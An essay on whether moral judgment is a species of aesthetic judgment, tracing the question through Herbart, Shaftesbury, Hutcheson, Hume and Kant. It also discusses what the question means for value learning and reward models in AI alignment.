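# Is moral judgment a kind of aesthetic judgment, and what follows for teaching human values to AI

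## What the claim means and why designers of AI might care

Moral judgments are about right and wrong, and aesthetic judgments are about beauty and ugliness. Philosophers have compared the two for centuries, and a few have held that moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment, so that calling an act wrong is much like calling a thing ugly. A guest at an office party might make both kinds of judgment in one evening. She sees a man imitate a colleague's stammer to get a laugh, with the colleague standing there, and thinks the joke is cruel. Walking home, she passes a new car park, a slab of stained concrete that blocks the view of the river, and thinks it is ugly.

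She reached both verdicts immediately and with feeling, without deriving either from a rule. Strandberg, in *A Structural Disanalogy Between Aesthetic and Ethical Value Judgments*, finds four features that moral and aesthetic verdicts share. People disagree about them more than they disagree about ordinary facts. The verdicts tend to motivate the people who make them. They can be mistaken whatever the judge feels, so a guest who laughed at the joke may be wrong about it, as may a driver who likes the car park. And people argue about them by pointing to features of the case, such as the colleague's red face or the stains on the concrete. Disagreement and motivation make the verdicts look like expressions of feeling, while the possibility of error and argument makes them look like statements of fact.

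The two cases also seem to differ. It isn't very puzzling if someone agrees that *Guernica* is a great painting but has had enough of pictures like it. If someone agrees that the joke is cruel, could easily stop it, and feels no pull at all to do so, that needs explaining. Strandberg's explanation is that moral demands apply to a person who has to act, while aesthetic verdicts are made by a person who looks or listens. The joke also has a victim, while the car park has none, or at least a less obvious one. And the guest's husband could condemn the joke on hearing about it, but would probably want to see the car park before calling it ugly. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental these differences are.

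A moral judgment is a verdict that an act, person or practice is right, wrong, good or bad, and it does more than report one's own liking. An aesthetic judgment is a verdict on something's beauty, ugliness, elegance or similar merit, and it usually rests on experience of the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) takes from Immanuel Kant two conditions for a judgment of beauty. The judgment must rest on felt pleasure or displeasure, and it must also claim to be correct in a way that other people ought to accept. According to the encyclopedia, the central puzzle of aesthetics is how a feeling could support such a claim. The guest's reaction to the joke raises much the same puzzle, which is one reason people keep comparing moral judgment with aesthetic judgment.

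### Process, status and justification

The claim that moral judgment is like aesthetic judgment can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim about process is that the same kind of mental process produces moral and aesthetic verdicts. David Hume traced both to feeling in the eighteenth century, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued more recently that moral verdicts, like aesthetic ones, are mostly quick feelings that people find reasons for afterwards. If that is right, the same kind of process makes the guest wince at the joke and at the car park.

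The claim about status is that moral and aesthetic verdicts, if true at all, are true in the same way and are equally objective. Most philosophers seem to doubt it. Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, describes a widespread assumption that moral facts do not depend on what anyone feels, while beauty does. On that assumption, slavery would be wrong even if ideally informed observers approved of it, but Venice is beautiful only because suitable observers take pleasure in it. Beauty would then be a response-dependent property, one that a thing has because suitable observers respond to it in a certain way, as some say of colour. Hanson argues that this unequal treatment is much harder to defend than its supporters think. The status claim leaves open whether moral and aesthetic facts depend on observers. A philosopher could hold that neither kind does,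 or that both do, as Kölbel (2020) does in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, using a notion that generalises response-dependence.

The claim about justification is that we owe other people the same kind of reasons for our moral verdicts as for our aesthetic ones. The guest can defend her opinion of the car park reasonably well by saying "Just look at it." But if she manages the man who told the joke and wants to dismiss him, he can fairly ask what exactly he did, whom it hurt, and whether she let someone else off for the same thing last year.

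The process claim can be true even if the status claim is false. The guest may recognise the cruelty and the ugliness through the same quick flash of distaste, yet the joke may be wrong because of what it did to the colleague, whatever any onlooker felt, while the ugliness of the car park consists in how it strikes people who look at it. The status claim can also be true without the process claim. Hanson points out that if beauty is a power to please a certain kind of observer, somebody who is not that kind of observer could discover what is beautiful by asking around, without feeling any pleasure. If moral facts were made up of observers' approval, somebody could discover them in the same way.

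Even if one process produces moral and aesthetic verdicts and they have the same status, they may need different justification. The dismissed man seems to have a right to reasons that the car park's architect lacks. This difference may depend more on what people do with a verdict than on whether it is moral or aesthetic. If the council pulled down the car park for being ugly, the owner would want reasons too, and would expect the council to apply the same standard to the multiplex next door.

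### What "a species of" would require

If moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment in the way that an oak is a kind of tree, then every moral verdict is an aesthetic verdict with some further feature that sets it apart from other aesthetic verdicts. A defender of the view has to say what that feature is.

The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart (1776–1841) explicitly held that moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he reasoned that all evaluative judgments are aesthetic and that ethics evaluates relations of the will. He modeled this on music. A single tone is neither beautiful nor ugly, but an interval or a chord can be either. Similarly, an act of will has no moral worth on its own and earns praise or blame only in relation to another will. In the party example, we would disapprove of the man's wish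 for a laugh in relation to his colleague's wish to be left in peace. Herbart named five such relations that call for approval, among them benevolence and fairness, and the philosopher Benedetto Croce describes them as aesthetic concepts applied to the will. The historian Merz reports that, in Herbart's scheme, ethical judgments differ from other aesthetic judgments because a feeling of obligation inevitably accompanies them.

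But Herbart, as Merz also notes, used the word "aesthetical" for every judgment of value, in contrast to judgments of truth. In this broad sense, it is almost trivial that moral judgments are aesthetic, and a critic could agree while still believing that morality has nothing to do with beauty. Herbart's view is more than a matter of vocabulary because it includes an account of how the verdicts arise. He held that they come immediately and involuntarily once a person with no stake in the matter has the object fully in view. This is a version of the claim about process, and it could turn out to be false.

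The poet Joseph Brodsky called aesthetics "the mother of ethics" in his *Nobel Lecture* (1987). He said that an infant who cries at a stranger or reaches out to one is making an aesthetic choice and has no moral categories yet. This claim is weaker than Herbart's thesis, because moral judgment could begin in infant likes and dislikes and become something else, just as chemistry grew out of alchemy without being a kind of alchemy.

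On a second view, moral and aesthetic judgment are two distinct kinds of evaluation. Philosophers often group them together as "value judgments", a habit that Came (2012) criticises in *Moral and aesthetic judgments reconsidered* for hiding their differences. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Shortt holds that moral judgment is practical and aesthetic judgment is disinterested, but that both grow from the effort to make sense of a shared human nature. According to a set of course notes titled *Marcia Eaton*, the philosopher Marcia Eaton also treats ethics and aesthetics as equals, with ethics neither a branch of aesthetics nor prior to it.

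The blog post *aesthetics are moral judgments* (srconstantin, 2015) reverses Herbart's view by counting aesthetic judgments as a kind of moral judgment. It argues that morality is a person's whole structure of priorities, and that a love of Bach reveals some of those priorities. This stretches "moral" as Herbart stretched "aesthetic", since a fondness for Camembert also becomes a moral matter. srconstantin also finds it easier to think of morality as "the aesthetics of human relationships", which suggests that once both words are this broad, it may matter little which kind of judgment is said to include the other.

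All of these views assume that moral judgments form a definite class. Sackris and Larsen, in *Are there "Moral" Judgments?*, survey attempts to define that class and find serious shortcomings in them. If they are right, the question of whether moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment has no exact answer, but we can still ask how similar the guest's two verdicts are in process, status or justification.

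### Liking and taste

People who compare values with tastes often have food in mind. In Kant's example, if one person enjoys Canary wine and another does not, neither is mistaken. Enjoying the wine is a bare liking, a preference that doesn't require anyone else to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, food experts know what will please a certain kind of palate, but it makes no sense to suppose that most people are wrong about what tastes good. It does make sense to suppose that most people are wrong about what is beautiful. Most people also think their own judgment of beauty has improved since they were young, which implies that some of their earlier judgments were wrong.

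Cultivated taste is a capacity to respond with feeling, and because training can improve it, some people judge better than others. Herbart held that a person who repeatedly makes aesthetic judgments slowly comes to feel pressure from them, a kind of conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Herbart gives the example of a trained musician, who makes countless small judgments about tempo and dynamics until music that conflicts with them simply seems wrong. Learning facts can also train taste. As a child, srconstantin found industrial landscapes horribly ugly, but came to see bridges and shipping containers as beautiful after learning what machines produce and how much care goes into making them. A moral response can change in a similar way, as when someone who laughed at a joke about a stammer learns what it is like to live with one.

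Not everyone believes in cultivated taste. Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* points out that untrained people like much of the art that experts look down on, and asks what the experts are supposed to be detecting. Physicists can check their claims against matter and energy. If people with trained taste can check their judgments only against the approval of other trained people, the training may amount to initiation into a group.

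"Values are like tastes" can mean nearly opposite things. If values are like bare likings, a man who enjoys a joke and a man who suffers from it simply have different preferences, and neither is right or wrong. If values are like cultivated taste, one of the two may be judging badly and could learn to judge better. Appreciating music is a cultivated taste, so evidence that moral judgment resembles it doesn't support a relativist who wants the first conclusion.

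### Value learning and reward models

Builders of AI systems have a practical stake in this question. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides aligning AI with human values into a technical part, how to get values into a system, and a normative part, which values to put there. Moral principles are difficult to state in a form that a machine can follow, so many researchers pursue value learning instead, in which the system learns what people value from their choices, ratings or statements rather than being given a fixed goal. The system might imitate a moral expert, if anyone can identify one, or infer the values of a great many people from large collections of data. Gabriel argues that both approaches still require a moral judgment, because somebody has to choose the expert or decide whose behaviour goes into the data. People can also be mistaken about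 what is right, so their existing choices cannot make a system ethical on their own.

Developers of language models commonly do this with a reward model, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as a neural network that maps a text to a number approximating human preference. Annotators read a prompt with two possible answers and mark the one they prefer. The network learns from many thousands of these comparisons to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) states the usual assumption that the further one answer's score is above the other's, the more likely a person is to prefer it. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

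When an annotator rejects an answer, the training data don't record why. She may have rejected it because it mocked someone, which is a moral judgment, because it was clumsily written, which is an aesthetic one, or because she likes short answers.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested how models choose between answers when a user's values favour one and the user's style preferences favour the other. They combined value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, with preferences about length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They then gave six models, four general language models acting as judges and two purpose-built reward models, a user's profile and asked which of two answers that user would prefer. When one answer matched only the user's values and the other only the user's style preferences, and the instructions did not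 rank the two, all six models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. The conversations were synthetic, and the experiment does not compare moral with aesthetic judgment proper, because a taste for long answers is closer to simple liking than to a judgment of beauty. It does show that a scoring system can rank a preference about presentation above a moral or cultural commitment, which is a poor result on almost any view of what values are.

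A designer teaching human values to an AI has to decide whose judgments to collect. If moral judgments are simply likings, the designer should ask everyone, since each person is the authority on what they like. If moral judgment is more like cultivated taste, there is a case for seeking out good judges, though this raises Gabriel's worry about who picks them.

The designer also has to combine judgments that conflict. Giving each user a system that suits them works when they disagree about the car park, but when they disagree about mocking the stammer, it could harm the person being mocked.

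A model must also extend the judgments to cases that no annotator saw. Many aestheticians hold that there are no laws of taste, so no formula leads from a building's measurements to its beauty. If morality were the same, designers would have to rely on examples, which do not fully determine how a model will generalise. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest. *The heterogeneity of human value types* raises the possibility that tastes, taboos, norms and emotions each generalise differently,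 so that a system with a single scale of preference would extend some of them wrongly, though the essay admits that the differences might not matter.

### What the evidence could show

Psychological experiments bear most directly on process. If a bad smell made people judge the joke more harshly, feeling would be influencing the verdict. The verdict might still be correct, so the question of status would remain open, and a person who cannot explain a moral verdict may still owe an explanation. Brain imaging also provides evidence about process, but less clearly, because one brain region can serve many tasks. An overlap between moral and aesthetic judgment may reflect something as general as finding a thing pleasant. Surveys can establish what status people believe their verdicts have and what reasons they expect from one another. These beliefs could be false, but a designer who has to justify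 a system to the public needs to know them.

The behaviour of AI models is a more unusual kind of evidence. If training a model on ugly prose or bad design also made its moral conduct worse, that would bear directly on how models extend judgments. It would be at most a hint about human psychology, because the link might come from how people write about beauty and goodness rather than how they judge them. Questions of status and justification depend mostly on philosophical argument, but it can tell us little about process, since reasoning alone cannot show whether the guest's two winces have a common cause.

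## Virtue as a kind of beauty in Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume

In the decades before Herbart's birth, three philosophers writing in English described virtue as a kind of beauty and moral judgment as a kind of taste. They were answering followers of Thomas Hobbes, who traced morality to self-interest, and rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that reason alone could discover it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Clarke held that denying the wrongness of killing an innocent person is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. Beauty suggested a third possibility, since people enjoy a beautiful landscape that they will never own, and they don't need proof that it is beautiful.

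### Shaftesbury's beauty of character

Anthony Ashley Cooper, the third Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713), believed that judging either morality or beauty correctly requires a proper appreciation of order and harmony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lord Shaftesbury* (2002). In morality, this is the order of the larger whole to which a creature belongs. A tiger is a good tiger if it contributes to the well-being of tigers, and a person is good if their motives aim directly at the good of humankind. Someone who helps others only under threat or for a reward is not good.

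Virtue also requires the ability to reflect on one's own motives. Suppose a man loses a fair contest, notices that he wants to hurt the winner, and dislikes that wish. Shaftesbury called the capacity for this second feeling the moral sense. Other animals can be good, because they too have kind affections, but they cannot reflect on those affections and so cannot be virtuous. On this account, the man who mocked his colleague's stammer should have found the joke ugly before anyone else did.

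The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Third Earl of Shaftesbury* explains that the comparison with beauty let Shaftesbury hold that goodness rests on objective features of the world and that people can want it for its own sake. He thought the moral sense works properly only when it favours motives that promote human well-being, so something is not right just because it pleases a person's moral sense. A bigot who takes pleasure in his hatreds, for example, has a faulty moral sense.

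Scholars disagree about how seriously Shaftesbury meant what he wrote about beauty. Some cite his private notebooks, which are full of Stoic exercises, and argue that he thought physical beauty worthless and wrote about it only to attract readers who would not have responded to a more austere morality. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that the essays he worked hard to publish are a better guide to his views than notes he wrote to steady himself in bad times. If the first group is right, he used the beauty of virtue mainly as a teaching device, and his writing is weak evidence that moral and aesthetic judgment are really alike.

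### Hutcheson's two internal senses

Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) turned the comparison into a theory of the mind. His *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) contains two treatises, the first on beauty and the second on virtue. His modern editor, Wolfgang Leidhold, suggests that he began with beauty because the idea of additional senses would meet less resistance there.

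Hutcheson defined a sense as any tendency of the mind to receive an idea from an object regardless of what we want. He argued that beauty needs a sense of its own, since people with perfect eyes and ears may get no pleasure from music or architecture. A poet who knows little about the plants in a landscape may take far more delight in the view than an expert who knows the form of every leaf and root. The pleasure comes immediately, before any thought of usefulness. Bribes cannot change it, so a man offered the whole world to find an ugly thing beautiful could only pretend to.

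Hutcheson then argued that the quality in objects that produces this pleasure is "Uniformity amidst Variety". Of two equally uniform figures, the more varied is more beautiful, and of two equally varied figures, the more uniform is. In modern terms, beauty increases with the product of the two, though he gave no unit for measuring either. He thought a square more beautiful than an equilateral triangle, and a hexagon more beautiful than a pentagon, because extra sides add variety. An equilateral triangle is more beautiful than a scalene one because it is more regular and has the same number of sides. He admitted that the rule fails when a figure has too many sides for the eye to keep track of, and that a heptagon may be less beautiful because it has no parallel sides. He cited children's preference for regular figures in their play as evidence that the taste is natural.

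The formula describes what causes the feeling. Hutcheson thought beauty itself was an idea in the mind, like cold or sweetness, and he did not see how anyone could call objects beautiful if no mind had a sense of beauty. Other animals may have different senses and find a paradise in what looks shapeless to us. In today's terms, he treated beauty as a response-dependent property.

The second treatise follows the same pattern. The moral sense is a tendency to be pleased by certain affections, actions and characters in rational beings, the ones we call virtuous. Through it we approve of benevolence, the desire for other people's happiness. To compare actions, Hutcheson looked at their results: "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". The early editions included algebra for these comparisons, but he cut the algebra from the fourth because some readers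 disliked it. He thought that God had "made Virtue a lovely Form" because people are too weak at reasoning and too busy to work out what conduct is best. He asked why gentlemen who boast of their taste in painting and poetry should be surprised to find in mankind a taste for beauty in characters.

Hutcheson's theory has two senses with two different objects, although his phrase "moral Sense of Beauty in Actions and Affections" sounds like Herbart's thesis. Uniformity amidst variety doesn't explain why kindness pleases us, since a kind act can be clumsy and disorganised. He also held that entirely different perceptions belong to different senses, and by that rule neither sense is a form of the other. His work therefore supports a modest version of the claim about process, that moral and aesthetic verdicts both begin in an immediate pleasure we do not choose.

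His evidence was mostly introspection and everyday observation, and he conceded that he might have exaggerated how far people agree about beauty. He explained many disagreements by association. A man who has taken an emetic in wine comes to loathe the wine, and people dislike a colour because they have seen it on those they look down on. He could therefore say that the underlying sense is the same in everyone, but this also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always find some association to blame.

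### Hume on approval as a pleasure

David Hume (1711–1776) kept the idea of a moral sense and gave a tighter argument for it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, moral distinctions can influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. To show that reason alone cannot influence action, Hume observed that a merchant can use arithmetic to work out how much she owes, but the sum will move her to act only if she wants to pay her debts.

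If reason alone does not reveal virtue and vice, some feeling must. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume holds that a character is virtuous or vicious because the sight of it causes "a pleasure or uneasiness of a particular kind". Feeling this particular pleasure is already feeling that the character is virtuous, so we do not infer the virtue from the pleasure. He says that judgments of beauty work the same way.

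Hume himself raised the objection that, since many things give pleasure, a comfortable chair might count as virtuous. He replied that the word "pleasure" covers feelings that barely resemble one another. Good music and good wine both please, and each is good only because it pleases, but nobody calls the wine harmonious or praises the flavour of the music. In the same way, the satisfaction we get from an object differs from what we get from a person's character, so we don't confuse the two.

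Hume added two differences. A feeling counts as moral only when it comes from considering a character in general, apart from our own interests, which is how we can respect an enemy's good qualities even when those qualities harm us. And virtue and vice always belong to somebody, so they arouse pride or humility when they are ours and love or hatred when they are someone else's. Inanimate objects often have no such connection to us.

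If moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment, Hume's distinctive pleasure in character, which brings love or pride with it, is a good candidate for what sets it apart. But his example of wine and music fits at least as well with the view that moral approval and the enjoyment of beauty are separate pleasures of the same general sort. Enjoying wine, after all, is not a kind of enjoying music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* suggests that moral approval and the enjoyment of beauty may not be ultimately distinguishable in his theory. Hume also relied on his readers to recognise the special feeling in themselves, so he offers little help to someone who finds nothing in common between admiring courage and admiring honesty except that both are admiration.

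### Sympathy and the general point of view

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume traces much of our sense of beauty and much of our moral feeling to sympathy, by which he means the way feelings pass from one person to another, as motion passes between strings tuned alike. A well-planned house pleases a visitor who will never live there, because he shares the owner's comfort in imagination. Justice pleases us because we share in the good it does to strangers.

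However, we sympathize more with friends than with strangers, and more with our compatriots than with foreigners. If approval came from sympathy, it ought to vary in the same way, yet we esteem the same virtues in China as in England.

Hume answered that we correct our feelings by adopting "steady and general points of view". A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't think it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look from nearby. Likewise, we may feel more affection for a loyal servant than for Marcus Brutus as we meet him in a history book. We still don't call the servant the better man, since we know Brutus would have moved us more if we had known him equally well. To judge a person's character, we consider how it affects those who deal with that person, whoever they are. Hume thought we learn to do this because conversation would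 be impossible if everyone judged only from their own position.

A verdict can therefore differ from what the speaker feels at the time. Hume admits that feelings often resist correction and that sometimes we correct only our language. A guest who dislikes the colleague with the stammer may know that the joke was cruel and still find it funny. This refines sentimentalism, the view that moral judgments rest on feelings of approval and disapproval. The judgment still depends on feeling, but on the feeling a person would have from a suitable position, which she can sometimes work out without having it.

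The passions do not always follow even a corrected verdict. Hume remarks that a badly planned house may displease him on its owner's behalf, though he would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it, and he thinks moral disapproval can also fail to prompt action. This narrows the gap Strandberg sees between a person unmoved by a great painting and one unmoved by cruelty. It does not undercut Hume's argument that morality must come from feeling because it influences action, since that argument requires only that moral verdicts can move people, not that they always do.

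### Reasoning before feeling

Comparing morality with taste can make moral judgment sound like a snap reaction. Hume knew the objection that people support claims about justice with long chains of argument, whereas nobody argues about whether another person is beautiful. In a criminal trial, the prisoner first disputes the facts and then argues that the acts, if they happened, were lawful. Reason plainly settles the first dispute, and according to the objection, it would be odd if an entirely different faculty settled the second.

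Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, distinguishes two kinds of beauty. Some beauty, especially in nature, pleases at first sight, and if it doesn't, no argument will help. In the fine arts, people often need a good deal of reasoning to feel the right response, and argument can correct "a false relish". Hume thinks moral beauty mostly resembles the beauty of the fine arts. In his view, the final verdict probably depends on a feeling that nature has given to the whole species, but reasoning must often prepare for it by establishing facts, drawing distinctions and comparing cases. For example, people naturally praise giving money to beggars until they think it encourages idleness. The ancients admired the assassination of tyrants, but later generations admired it less once they had learned from history that it makes rulers more suspicious and cruel.

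Hume describes this order more strictly in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*. A geometer reasons from known relations to unknown ones, but a moral judge needs all the relevant facts first, such as which of two men attacked the other. Once she has them, she has nothing left to work out, and she responds with a feeling. Hume compares this to seeing beauty. Euclid explained every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty, because beauty is an effect of the figure on a mind. An architect can describe each part of a pillar but will not find its beauty in any of them. Similarly, a listener who felt no indignation when Cicero described the crimes of Verres, a corrupt Roman governor, could not have found the villainy by looking for another fact.

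A rationalist can reply that this assumes what Hume needs to prove. If the wrongness of an act is itself a fact, a judge who has not yet recognised it does not have all the facts. Hume also argues that wrongness does not consist in relations. A sapling that grows over its parent tree and kills it stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to Agrippina, the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the sapling. But the rationalist can say that the relations differ, since Nero knew what he was doing and the sapling did not.

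Hume's account differs from Haidt's, in which people mostly find their reasons after reaching a verdict. In the *Treatise*, Hume allows that we approve of wit and easy manners immediately, by taste, but he thinks that reflection on the effects of conduct has far more influence and determines "all the great lines of our duty".

### The standard of taste

If moral and aesthetic verdicts both rest on feeling, it is not obvious how one verdict could be better than another. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), first sets out the case that none is. On this view, only opinions can be false, because they refer to something beyond themselves and feelings do not. Of a thousand different opinions on one subject, only one is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object may all be right, because none represents what is in the object. Everyone should then be content with their own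 feelings, and looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for real sweetness.

Hume accepted that beauty is not a quality in objects, but he rejected the conclusion that all tastes are equal. He thought that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. In his view, people believe in the equality of tastes only when the works are close in merit. This reply shows that hardly anyone follows the principle in practice, but it doesn't show where the argument for it goes wrong. It also depends on agreement that may not last. In the sentence comparing Ogilby with Milton, Hume also treats Bunyan as plainly inferior to the essayist Addison, and few readers today would agree.

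Hume therefore had to explain how a feeling can be faulty without being false. A man with a fever does not trust his sense of taste, and we take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, even if colour exists only in the senses. Hume thought that human nature similarly makes certain things apt to please, and that when they fail to, something is wrong with the observer or the circumstances. Critics learn which things these are from experience, by looking at what has pleased people in many countries and periods. Homer, for example, pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

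Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what a healthy taste can do. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume called their ability delicacy, the power to detect every ingredient in a mixture, however faint.

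In the arts, general rules can serve as proof, as the key did in the cask. A critic can state a rule to someone who doubts him, show the doubter works in which he already feels its effect, and then show that it applies to the work in dispute. The doubter then has to conclude that he missed something. The kinsmen's taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been much harder to prove.

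The key proves that the kinsmen detected leather and iron, but not that leather and iron make a wine worse. A drinker who noticed the leather and enjoyed it would have an equally delicate palate. To count the leather as a defect, Hume also has to claim that people with healthy palates generally dislike it.

Delicacy is one of five marks by which Hume identifies a true judge. Another is good sense, which a critic needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. A judge must also have practice, because first impressions are confused, and even an experienced critic should read an important work more than once. She must have made comparisons, since someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. Finally, she must be free from prejudice, which means forgetting any friendship or quarrel with the author and imagining herself as part of the work's intended audience.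 People with all five marks are rare, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

Most of these requirements would also suit a moral judge, and freedom from prejudice closely resembles the general point of view in the *Treatise*. But Hume thought few people are qualified to judge art, whereas he expected everyone to learn from ordinary conversation how to correct their moral feelings. The idea of cultivated taste therefore fits his theory of art more closely than his theory of morals.

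Hume thought that even good judges will sometimes disagree, for two reasons that are nobody's fault. One is temperament. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The other is the customs of one's time and country, which make it harder to enjoy an epic in which princesses fetch water from the spring. Philosophers now call such cases faultless disagreement, meaning that neither side is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still dispute how much disagreement Hume expected among true judges.

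### Hume's exception for morals

Hume allows for differences of custom, so he thinks readers should forgive the unfamiliar clothes and simple habits in ancient poetry. But if a poet depicts vicious conduct without any sign of disapproval, Hume counts this as a real defect in the poem, and he finds it even in Homer. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he writes.

Hume did not object in the same way to false beliefs. He thought readers need only a little imagination to accept an outdated philosophy, or the pagan gods, for the length of a poem. But he thought religion spoils a work when it turns into bigotry or superstition. His example of bigotry is a scene in Racine's *Athalie*, in which the priest Joad finds Josabet talking to an enemy of their faith and asks whether she isn't afraid that the earth will open and flames devour them both.

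Hume gave a psychological and a moral reason for refusing to change our moral feelings to suit a writer. Changing them requires "a very violent effort", while entertaining a strange opinion does not. And a man who is confident in his moral standard should not corrupt his feelings, even for a moment, to please a writer.

The exception seems to damage the parallel between morals and taste. Moral standards also vary with age and country, as Hume notes at the start of the essay. Homer's idea of heroism included more ferocity, and his idea of prudence more lying, than the French writer Fénelon would accept. If differences of custom about beauty can be blameless, Hume needs to explain why these moral differences are not. Otherwise, he gives moral verdicts an authority over other cultures that he denies to some verdicts about beauty.

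The exception can also be read as bringing morality and beauty closer together, because the vicious manners make the poem worse as a poem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hume drew no sharp line between moral and aesthetic taste. A reader cannot switch off her moral response to the characters, so it becomes part of her final feeling about the work. Kant later insisted on a complete separation between the two kinds of judgment.

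Hume still has to explain why his refusal is not a prejudice, since he tells critics to imagine themselves in the position of the original audience. He cannot appeal to his confidence, because the Parisians who applauded Joad were presumably confident too. The *Treatise* contains a better answer, though he does not use it in the essay. A judge who takes the general point of view considers everyone whom a character affects. It would be hard to approve of Joad's hatred while sympathising much with its targets, whereas a preference for Ovid over Tacitus harms nobody. If this is the right defence, Hume can still hold that we reach moral and aesthetic verdicts by the same kind of process. Moral verdicts differ because other people have a stake in them, which affects the justification we owe those people more than how we reach the verdicts.

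### The circularity objection

Several commentators have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. If good works are the ones that true judges approve of, and true judges are the people who approve of good works, his standard gives us no way to identify either. A moral version of the theory would face the same problem, since it would define wrong acts as those that good judges condemn and good judges as those who condemn wrong acts.

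Hume asked how anyone could tell true critics from pretenders. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people can settle by evidence and argument like any other. His reply breaks the simple circle, because people can identify true critics without first agreeing on which works are good. They can find out whether a reviewer has read many poems or is the poet's brother, and they can test a wine taster's palate by seeing whether he detects a key hidden in the barrel.

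The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many scholars since Peter Kivy's work in the 1960s have worried about a regress instead. Someone has to decide whether a critic's feelings are delicate enough and whether she has made the right comparisons, and these decisions also require good judgment. Among the marks of a good critic, practice and prejudice leave fairly plain evidence, but good sense is harder to assess, because deciding whether a critic has understood what a poem is for comes close to judging the poem. Hume's best reply is that people of good sense show it in other parts of life too, so we have some evidence of it that doesn't depend on their opinions about art.

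Some interpreters avoid the problem by changing the standard. Timothy Costelloe holds that Hume's real standard is the general rules of art, although Hume never gives a clear example of one. James Shelley argues that the true judges are ideal critics who never disagree, but nobody can consult an ideal critic. Others emphasise the verdict of qualified judges over many centuries and cultures, which should cancel out local prejudices. But Hume says that every convert to a great writer helps to convert others. An inherited fashion would spread in the same way, so a long reputation does not fully answer the suspicion raised on Astral Codex Ten that trained taste is initiation into a group.

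The circularity objection is more serious in morals. Hume says that Nero knew every relevant fact when he killed his mother, and that we condemn him because of "the rectitude of our disposition", not because we see something that he missed. If the only evidence of our rectitude is that we condemn such murders, the argument is circular again. Hume can partly answer this, since he also says that revenge, fear or interest drove Nero, and that years of flattery and crime had hardened him. We could disqualify Nero as a judge on these grounds without presupposing that the murder was wrong.

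A spectator with nothing at stake who noticed every sign of a victim's pain and enjoyed seeing it would be harder to exclude. He could have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing many cases and freedom from ordinary prejudice. Hume's only argument against him is that no one entirely lacks moral feeling except through disease or madness. That psychological claim may not hold for everyone. Anyone who used Hume's five marks to choose moral judges, or raters for an AI system, would probably need to add concern for other people as a sixth.

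## Arguments that moral and aesthetic judgments differ

Hume treated moral approval and the enjoyment of beauty as closely related pleasures. Immanuel Kant, writing fifty years after Hume's *Treatise*, thought they differed in kind because only moral approval is tied to duty. Several later philosophers have defended versions of this difference without relying on Kant's system, and a few have argued that the difference is much weaker than it looks.

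### The pleasant, the beautiful and the good

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant says that someone who asks him whether a palace is beautiful wants to know only whether the sight of it pleases him, however little he cares that it exists. He could reply that he dislikes things built only to be stared at, that he agrees with the Iroquois chief who liked nothing in Paris better than the cook-shops, or that he、like Rousseau, condemns the great for wasting the people's labour on such luxuries. Kant grants all of this but says it doesn't answer the question.

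Kant calls satisfaction in a thing's existence an interest, and he thinks every interest involves desire. Pleasure in beauty is disinterested, unlike pleasure in a tasty dish, which makes us want more like it. Moral approval isn't disinterested either. In Kant's view, willing something is the same as taking an interest in its existence, so a guest who judges that the man should stop mocking his colleague cares whether he stops.

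The good also differs from the beautiful because, to call something good, we need a concept of what sort of thing it ought to be. A spicy dish is pleasant, but we judge that it is not good when we consider the stomach ache that will follow. Flowers and ornamental patterns of leaves please us without our knowing what they are for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains that, for Kant, beautiful objects affect us as if they had a purpose, although we can find no particular purpose in them.

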